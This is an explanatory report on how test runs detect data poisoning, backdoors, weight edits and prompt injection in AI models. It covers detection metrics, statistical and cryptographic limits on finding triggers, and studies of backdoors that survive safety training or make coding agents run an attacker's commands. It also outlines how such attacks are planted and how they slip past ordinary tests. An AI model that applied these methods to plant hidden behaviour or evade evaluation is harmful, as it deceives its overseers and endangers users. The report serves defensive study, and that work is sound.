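# Using Test Runs to Detect Attacks on AI Models

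## Attacks on AI models and the test runs used to find them

Attackers can change how an AI model behaves by corrupting its training data, altering the model itself, or planting instructions in text it reads while in use. Inspection alone rarely reveals the change. A reviewer can read conventional software line by line, but a model consists mostly of numbers that make no sense to the human eye, as the software security nonprofit OWASP points out in *Development-time threats*. Much of the work of finding tampered models therefore relies on test runs, in which somebody runs the model on chosen inputs and examines its outputs or, where access allows, its internal signals.

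Some detection methods look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. This works best on small models with clean copies for comparison and is much weaker on large, complex models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI research programme at the US intelligence agency IARPA (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026).

### How a model is built and where an attacker can intervene

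A language model is a large neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often with human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

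A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Many products also fetch documents, such as web pages or company files, when a question arrives and give them to the model with the question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often carry out these steps. The company that deploys a model may therefore know little about how it was made.

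Each step gives an attacker an opening. Developers collect training text from too many public sources to check all of it, so an attacker can corrupt some of the text to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included corrupted documents. The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents but succeeded with 250 at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack made the models produce gibberish after a particular string of text. This behaviour is crude, and Anthropic, the AI company that took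 part in the study, describes it as low-stakes. More complicated behaviour might need more documents.

An attacker with access to a model's weights can plant hidden behaviour without poisoning any web pages. Reese and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes hidden behaviour into it, and uploads the result under a similar name. They also describe techniques that edit weights directly to change a single fact the model has learned. One research team adapted such a technique to plant hidden behaviour, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

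Attackers can use the other two openings without changing the weights. Someone who can edit the system prompt can change how the product behaves in every conversation. Someone who can write to a document the model will later retrieve may be able to steer the model without using the product. According to NIST, this last weakness exists because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a web page can work as a command.

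### What an attack changes

Some attacks, which NIST calls availability poisoning and OWASP calls sabotage, damage a model's overall performance. In an early example from 2008, researchers showed that adding spam messages full of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data could make the filter block legitimate mail too. Because this kind of damage affects ordinary inputs, users encounter it in normal use.

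Other attacks change the model's answers on only one subject. For instance, a model might give false information about one company's products but remain reliable on everything else. Anyone who asks about that subject gets the altered answer.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the target answer agreed with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the fine-tuned model answers Lima, but when the phrase comes before the same question, it answers Quito. The model's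 everyday behaviour does not reveal the trigger phrase.

Triggers can be much broader than a phrase. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that responds to the topic of computer science. This resembles an attack on one subject, except that a topic can switch on behaviour unrelated to it, such as compliance with harmful requests. OWASP treats "targeted data poisoning" and "backdoor" as names for the same thing, while NIST distinguishes between them. "Planted behaviour" is a convenient term for anything that someone has deliberately trained into a model without disclosing it, with or without a trigger.

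Prompt injection can work on a model that no one has tampered with. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to change what it does. For example, an assistant that summarises a person's mail might read a message telling it to forward other messages to a stranger. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come from a third party and the user is often the victim. In direct prompt injection, users type the overriding instructions themselves.

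These attacks also differ in how long they last. Poisoning and weight editing change the model, and every copy keeps the change until someone retrains or replaces it. This includes backdoors, even those that affect only one answer in a million. A prompt injection lasts only while the injected text remains in the model's input. Altered system prompts and document stores fall in between because they leave the weights intact, but the bad text returns with every conversation or relevant search.

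Testers can look for a lasting change to a model before anyone uses it. A prompt injection does not exist until the text arrives, so a test has to examine that particular input. OWASP advises developers to record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it before deployment, which exposes any later edit to the file. This check misses poisoned training data, because the weights were already affected when the fingerprint was recorded.

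### Four kinds of test run

The simplest test run asks the model a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a baseline, a trusted record of how the model or a trusted version of it behaved before any suspected attack. OWASP's *General controls* recommends repeating such tests after each round of training, before deployment and periodically in operation. It also suggests storing the questions away from the model and its training data, since an attacker who can alter both the model and the test can make the results meaningless. This approach is suited to detecting general damage, and can also detect changed answers on one subject if the questions cover it.

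For backdoors, testers may have to search for the trigger. The models in Khilar's main experiments have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about six billion billion possible phrases of that length, far too many to guess. Trigger inversion instead works backward from the misbehaviour. A program starts with a candidate input, measures how strongly it pushes the model towards some suspicious output, changes the input to strengthen the push, and repeats. Reese and colleagues judged this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, though it takes a lot of computation.

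Many such searches need white-box access, meaning that the tester can see the model's weights and internal activity. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Some commercial services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. These can reveal a shift in which tokens the model favors before the output text changes.

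In an open-ended audit, the auditors do not know what the planted behaviour is, or whether there is any, so they question the model across many subjects and situations and follow up anything odd. This resembles what NIST calls red teaming, a structured effort to find flaws that often uses an attacker's methods. Routine checks for other problems can also reveal tampering. OWASP notes that test runs for unwanted bias may expose an attack, because an attack can cause bias.

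In the last kind of test run, the tester runs one suspicious input again, usually in altered form, and compares the answers. OWASP describes STRIP, a technique that makes random changes to an input and measures how much the model's predictions vary. Predictions for an ordinary input usually vary because the changes remove information the model was relying on. If the input contains a trigger, the predictions tend to stay the same because the trigger forces the same output whatever surrounds it. SmoothLLM, a related method in NIST's taxonomy, runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results to reduce the effect of hostile prompts. It requires several runs for every prompt and may make the answers worse.

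### How researchers measure attacks and tests

Suppose a laboratory plants a backdoor in a question-answering model and then asks it 1,000 ordinary questions. The model answers 880 correctly, so its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs that contain no attack, is 88%. The planted behaviour appears on 3 of the 1,000 questions even though the trigger is absent, a false trigger rate of 0.3%. The laboratory then asks 200 questions that contain the trigger, and the model does what the attacker wants on 190 of them, so the attack success rate is 95%.

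*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines clean accuracy and attack success rate as simple proportions of this kind. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) added a measure of false triggers, because a backdoor that activates at the wrong time may be noticed. The invented numbers are close to real ones. Khilar's models had a clean accuracy of about 0.88 and an attack success rate near 1.00. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports attack success above 94% in every configuration, measured on 1,000 triggered queries. On 5,000 ordinary queries, one-word triggers misfired about 1% of the time, and triggers of two or three words no more than 0.3%. Souly and colleagues also tested look-alike triggers to see how precisely the model had learned the real one.

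These three measures describe the attack. To describe the test, the laboratory needs a detector, which is any procedure that turns test runs into a verdict. Say the detector gives each of the nine models a suspicion score. The four backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the five clean ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones. Its false positive rate, the share of unattacked models or inputs that a test wrongly flags, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four backdoored models but wrongly flags two clean ones, which doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

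A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every threshold, with the share of attacked models caught on one axis and the false positive rate on the other. The area under the curve, or ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attacked model scores higher in 18 of them, so the ROC AUC is 18/20, or 0.90. In the other two pairs, the attacked model scores 0.3 and the clean models score 0.6 and 0.4. Random guessing would give an ROC AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

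TrojAI adopted ROC AUC as its main measure after trying one that heavily penalized confident mistakes. According to Reese and colleagues, teams had been spending much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence scores. But ROC AUC doesn't specify the threshold for raising an alarm, so *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports how many triggered inputs its detector catches at a false positive rate of 5%. To check false alarms on clean models, the paper sets the threshold on 50 clean prompts and tests it on 50 others. With only 50 test prompts, each false alarm changes the measured rate by two percentage points.

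*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses "false positive rate" for what this report calls the false trigger rate, which is how often a backdoor activates when it shouldn't. In detection work, the term means how often a detector raises a false alarm.

A bigger difficulty is that most of these measures require knowing which models were tampered with or what the trigger is. The laboratory knows both because it did the tampering, but a company that has just bought a single model knows neither. The company can measure accuracy on its own questions, but it cannot calculate an attack success rate for a trigger it has never seen.

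### Accuracy testing and attack detection

Accuracy tests and attack detection can use the same model and even some of the same questions, but they serve different purposes.

| | Accuracy testing | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How often does the model answer correctly? | Has someone changed what the model does? |
| Inputs chosen | A sample of what users normally ask | Ordinary inputs, unusual ones that might set off planted behaviour, or one suspicious input |
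| Comparison made | The model's answers against an answer key | The model's behaviour against a baseline, a trusted model, or its own behaviour on altered inputs |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong answer | A sign of planted behaviour or injected instructions, even in a correct answer |
| Opponent assumed? | No; mistakes happen by accident | Yes, possibly an adaptive attacker who knows the defence, or learns from its responses, and adjusts |

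An example from OWASP shows why the choice of test inputs matters. An attacker adds pictures of houses, labelled as fighter planes, to the training data for a missile's camera system. A good test set contains houses and may reveal the problem. If the attacker adds only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors, the test set probably contains no such houses, and the attacker can later paint crosses on real doors to make the missile mistake those houses for planes.

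A correct answer can also hide an attack. Reese and colleagues describe language models that responded to a trigger by answering the user's question correctly and then advertising a fictional product. A grader that checked only the answer would mark these responses correct.

Wrong answers often have causes other than an attack. A model may learn a bad shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and then fail in ways that look like sabotage. False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, and many turned out to be ordinary classification errors. The organisers tried to make their test models as accurate as they could, so that detectors would mistake fewer ordinary errors for attacks, but the competing teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms.

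## What theory and statistics say a test run can detect

A test run covers only a tiny sample of the inputs a model could receive, so whether it finds an attack depends partly on luck, which statistics can quantify. Cryptography sets a stricter limit, because some backdoors would escape any test that finishes in a practical amount of time.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a fraction q of the inputs a tester might draw contains the trigger. One random input misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is therefore

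1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one input in 10,000, a thousand random test inputs have only a 9.5% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 30,000. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule. If the trigger appears in a fraction q of inputs, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/q random inputs to keep the probability of missing it down to η. For η = 5%, that is roughly 3/q.

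If 1,000 random inputs produce no misbehaviour, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in 1,000 such inputs trigger it. A model that handles a million inputs a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times daily. These figures assume that the trigger always works and that the tester always recognises the result. If the planted behaviour appears only half the time when the trigger is present, the tester needs twice as many inputs for the same confidence.

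Random sampling works fairly well for accidental faults, but an attacker can choose q. A tester trying a billion random four-token phrases every second would need more than 500 years for a 95% chance of hitting the one Khilar used, and would first have to know that it was four tokens long. The attacker can type the phrase at any time, so a trigger that almost never appears in tests can be common in use.

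Srivastava's analysis treats the trigger's frequency in tests separately from its frequency in deployment. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but one deployed input in 10, and always causes harm. The backdoored model then does harm on 10% of deployed inputs, and a clean model does none. Srivastava's bound implies that any method of estimating the rate of harm in deployment from 1,000 random tests will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for at least one of these two models.

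Choosing each input in light of earlier answers may not help. Srivastava describes triggers scattered so evenly among the possible inputs that every new query has the same chance of hitting one, whatever the tester has already seen. Srivastava's proof assumes that the model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent, but trained backdoors often break this assumption. The one-word triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* misfired on about 1% of ordinary queries, so 300 queries would have had a 95% chance of showing the planted behaviour at least once. Trigger inversion relies on subtler signs of the backdoor, which appear when an input only partly resembles the trigger.

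Testers can learn more from each run by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a target behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. This works when there is a trend to extend, but a carefully made backdoor might produce no near misses and therefore no trend.

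### Changes that averages hide

A tester can look for general damage by measuring a model's accuracy before and after a suspected attack, but each measurement is uncertain because it covers only a sample of questions.

Suppose an attack lowers a model's true accuracy from 90% to 89%, and the tester measures each figure on a separate random set of n questions. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0900 before the attack and 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979 after it. The variances of independent measurements add, so the measured difference has a variance of 0.1879/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.1879/n).

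The tester must also decide how often the test may be wrong. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that, when accuracy hasn't changed, the test will report a rise or fall 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that it will detect a real one-point fall 80% of the time. Under a normal distribution, the first choice puts the threshold 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the second requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The difference of 0.01 must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

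n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1879 / 0.01² ≈ 14,700 questions in each set

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula and recommends asking both models the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so comparing their answers question by question removes much of the noise.

In the most favourable case, an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same question, and every answer that the attack changes goes from right to wrong. The loss on each question is then 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.01 − 0.01² = 0.0099. Replacing 0.1879 with this variance gives about 780 questions. Only about eight answers change in a sample that small, so the normal distribution is a rough guide, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same result. Six changes, all for the worse, are enough for 5% significance, and 800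 questions produce at least six of them 81% of the time.

If outputs were repeatable, a single changed answer would show that the system had changed, and 300 questions would give a 95% chance of seeing one. More questions are needed to show that accuracy has fallen on questions of this kind in general.

Language models in use are less repeatable than this. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model with eight billion weights twice on about 25,000 questions, using the same hardware, software and settings. Between the two runs, 1.3% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or software raised the share to as much as 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors cause these flips, because computers can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order.

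Harmless flips go in both directions and roughly cancel out, but they add noise. The table shows how many questions a tester needs to detect the same one-point fall if the attack's changes occur in addition to these flips.

| Comparison | Variance per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question sets | 0.1879 | About 14,700 per set |
| Same questions, repeatable outputs | 0.0099 | About 780 |
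| Same questions, 1.3% harmless flips | 0.0229 | About 1,800 |
| Same questions, 2.8% harmless flips | 0.0379 | About 3,000 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the number of questions a paired test needs depends on both the size of the drop and how often the two models agree.

Kübler and colleagues use a version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores questions on which the two models score the same and counts how many answers flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If accuracy hasn't changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so an excess of flips from right to wrong is evidence of damage. The test detected a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points when a model with 70 billion weights stored some intermediate values at lower precision. About 850 of some 20,000 answers flipped, with about 60 more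 flips for the worse than for the better.

All of this assumes the questions are independent. Miller found that on one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Since the number of questions needed grows with the square of the standard error, a test planned on that assumption would have about a ninth of the questions it needs. The mistake may be common, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

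An attack on one subject is even harder to detect from average accuracy. Suppose an attacker makes every answer wrong on a subject that accounts for 0.5% of the questions. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.55%, and detecting that drop with separate question sets takes about 71,000 questions in each. Ten questions on that subject would be enough to reveal the attack, but the tester would have to know which subject to ask about.

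Kübler and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "max drop" test that finds the group of questions with the most striking fall in score, then simulates how often chance alone would produce a fall that striking in any group. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one group was affected, while pooling all the questions worked best when damage was widespread. They also suggest saving time by dropping questions whose scores never change when the model answers them repeatedly with some added randomness. That makes sense for detecting accidental damage from compression, but it is riskier against an attacker, who may have changed an answer that the model had always got right.

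### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own records, but a dishonest firm could still build in a backdoor. It could then tell paying applicants which tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval.

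They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out searching through every possible secret key. They prove separate results for observers with black-box and white-box access.

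The black-box result covers any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes the same. The backdoor works like a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key for producing valid signatures, and the altered model can check signatures but not produce them. An input with a valid signature gets the answer the attacker wants, and every other input gets the original model's answer. Without the key, a tester can't forge a signature and so can't find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing inputs with valid signatures doesn't help the tester make new ones. But someone who inspects the model's internal structure may notice the part that checks signatures.

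The white-box result applies even to observers who can see all the weights and training data, but it covers far fewer models. It is limited to networks with a single hidden layer, where the first set of weights is drawn at random and stays fixed while training adjusts the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one such type of network, detecting the tampering would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

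Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. Developers normally then adjust all of a network's weights, and the paper leaves open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness, which is that in the lattice-based construction an outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's.

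Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result, again only for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The clean and backdoored versions of these networks are so close statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart, and the remaining difference shrinks as the first layer compresses more. The secret key lets the attacker alter any input substantially while leaving the model's output almost unchanged, which is a more limited power than choosing the output freely. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can make such changes efficiently. The researchers demonstrated the attack with a small picture of an ankle boot.

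Language models are harder to cover. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of the white-box result to some of them, but it depends on a technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. In that work, even the honest models have to contain scrambled programs.

A universal test would have to catch every backdoor, so a single backdoor that escapes all efficient tests rules out an efficient universal test. This does not show how many real backdoors escape. The theorems also assume an attacker who controls the model's construction or its random numbers, and someone who plants documents on the web controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

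Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, derive a similar limit without using cryptography. They consider a detector that is given all the training data and an exact description of clean data, but no information about the attacker's method. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, any such detector will do no better than a coin toss against at least one combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, the detector needs a huge training set to do better. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades, with clean and poisoned data that overlap by a tenth, their formula requires more than 10⁹⁰⁰ images to reach an error rate of 10%. But this is a worst case over every conceivable attack, and they note that detectors designed for particular attacks do succeed.

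A defender may also be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a model's outputs over several noisy copies of an input, much as SmoothLLM does. The method works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change.

### When a defender can win

It can be easier to decide whether one particular input has set off a backdoor than to search a whole model for a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the first task as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a model that gives yes-or-no answers. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker alters the model to flip its answer to the trigger. The alteration may change the answers to at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original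 model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

Whether the defender wins depends on how flexible the models are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

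To win, the defender repeatedly records the suspect model's answers to a fresh random sample of ordinary inputs and uses them to build a substitute that predicts the answer to the suspicious input. If most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it probably includes none of the altered ones. A trigger's rarity, which hides it from random tests, therefore helps the defender here. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that alters one input in ten million, the proof shows that the defender's error rate is about 0.15% or less. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the guarantee would cover only extraordinarily rare triggers. The general strategy is also too slow to be practical.

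When computing power is limited, an efficient defence exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree answers by following a path of yes-or-no questions, and a path with k questions applies to only 1 in 2ᵏ uniformly random inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually involves a long path, so the defender only has to check the length of the suspicious input's path. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so that any two of similar size with identical behaviour become indistinguishable.

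The successful defences depend on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the original and altered models interchangeable, so the defender would have no way to tell which was which. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so these guarantees don't directly apply to them.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) restricts the attacker in another way. The attacker may invent any rule for which inputs count as triggers, but can teach it to the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender who has similar examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, using no more examples than the attacker did. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

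Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule began to succeed together. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem rules out signature-like protection for a large class of poisoning attacks, but not for attacks that edit weights or tamper with random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has a supply of correctly labelled triggers, and it provides no way to find the first one.

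### What an alarm is worth

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a test catches 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned. Among 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned, and the test flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, are poisoned.

If s is the share of poisoned models that the test catches, f its false positive rate and r the share of models that are poisoned, the share of alarms that are right is

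sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

The ROC AUC does not depend on r, so a detector can have an excellent AUC even when most of its alarms are false.

An alarm in this example is still useful, since it raises the probability that a model is poisoned from 0.1% to 8%. A pass lowers it to about 0.012%. Nobody knows what share of models are poisoned, and it surely varies with where the models come from. If 10% of the models from an untrustworthy source were poisoned, 91% of the same test's alarms would be correct.

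A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were fully independent, a model that failed both tests would have an 89% chance of being poisoned. Real errors are unlikely to be that independent. For instance, the ordinary classification errors that caused many of TrojAI's false alarms could easily cause false alarms in both tests.

Lowering the false positive rate helps too, but a low rate is hard to confirm. For half the alarms to be right when 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, the test can wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of clean models. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms, according to the rare-trigger formula. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defences had been tried only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones. A test that raised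 no false alarms on 50 clean models could still have a true false positive rate of nearly 6%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

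## Whether ordinary accuracy tests notice a poisoned model

OWASP recommends continuous validation, which means frequently testing a model on a suitable set of questions, to detect sudden changes caused by data poisoning and other lasting attacks. It warns that this is usually a poor way to find backdoors, because test sets don't normally contain the trigger and attackers often design backdoors to pass such tests. Researchers have checked both claims by poisoning models and then giving them ordinary tests.

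### When to test and how to respond

OWASP recommends testing a model after each round of training and before deployment, which can keep a poisoned model from reaching users. Once the model is in operation, OWASP calls for periodic tests if the remaining risk of tampering is too high to accept. With weekly tests, a model that someone alters in operation could misbehave for up to a week before the next test.

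If the operator stores the test questions separately, as OWASP also suggests, the test may still work after an attacker has compromised everything else. Public benchmarks lack this advantage because an attacker can run them on a poisoned model before releasing the model.

A fall in scores doesn't prove an attack. Configuration errors can also lower scores, as can changes in the world that leave the model out of date. OWASP suggests investigating the cause and, in the meantime, keeping the model running if the problem is small and temporary. Otherwise the operator can restore an earlier version, restrict the model to low-risk tasks, have people check its riskier outputs, or switch it off. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version predates the poisoning.

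### General damage

Damage that affects ordinary inputs should be the easiest to find, because almost any sample of questions will include some that the model now gets wrong. Large drops in accuracy also take far fewer questions to detect than small ones. With separate question sets, detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 700 questions in each set, while detecting a drop from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700.

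Even a clear drop in accuracy would not show that a model was poisoned, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model worse at other tasks. Researchers can compare the poisoned model with a copy fine-tuned on clean data, but a company that has bought a fine-tuned model rarely has such a copy.

Souly and colleagues poisoned models to write gibberish after a trigger. They measured the damage on 300 test prompts by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. A model that always wrote like this would fail any test of language ability, but the poisoned models wrote coherently on the same prompts without the trigger.

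### False medical knowledge

An attacker can also corrupt what a model says about a few subjects. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the rise in harmful completions at 4.8%. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models.

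The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that the model with 0.001% poison had four billion weights and trained on about 105 billion tokens. Roughly a million of those tokens were poison, equal to about 1,700 fake articles of average length. This was the lowest dose at which the researchers found a significant rise in harmful answers. They also trained smaller models, with 1.3 billion weights, on text that was 0.5% or 1% misinformation.

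The benchmarks tested general language ability, common sense and medical knowledge. One of the medical benchmarks, MedMCQA, draws on entrance exams covering more than 2,000 healthcare topics. The researchers used 4,183 of its questions, or about two per topic. If poisoning made the model start failing every question on ten topics, after previously answering them all correctly, its score would fall by about half a percentage point, less than the test's sampling error of roughly 0.7 points.

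The benchmarks and the test for harm also used different tasks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue short prompts, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. A model might favour the right option in an exam but write something dangerous when continuing a prompt. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on professional medical exams and so had little accuracy to lose. Unchanged scores would be more surprising for larger models that do well on these exams.

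Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers directly. Their program extracts medical claims from a passage and looks for them in a database of about 416,000 known relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, although about a fifth of those it flagged were harmless. This kind of check can protect patients from dangerous answers caused by either an attack or an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the model.

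### Backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed that backdoors fine-tuned into language models can survive later safety training. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team had not planted them during pre-training.

In Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, and their fine-tuning experiments gave a similar result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they poisoned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

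Ordinary tests of ability and safety gave little sign of the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests, and usually did so even when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger. On standard language benchmarks, they performed about as well as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors planted during pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into a product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

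The question matters most for agents, models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pre-training text alone could have this effect. The researchers, who included staff and fellows at Anthropic and students at Berkeley and Illinois, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data.

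After pre-training, the poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. After all later training, the poisoned agents got the first token of the correct command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean agent, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. The command-line test has only 300 requests, so each first-token score has a sampling error of nearly three points. The test rules out a large loss of ability but could easily miss a loss of a point or two.

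Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. They ran each triggered prompt 32 times and reported two rates. The single-run rate is the share of all runs in which the agent gave the attacker's command. The any-of-32 rate is the share of prompts for which it did so at least once.

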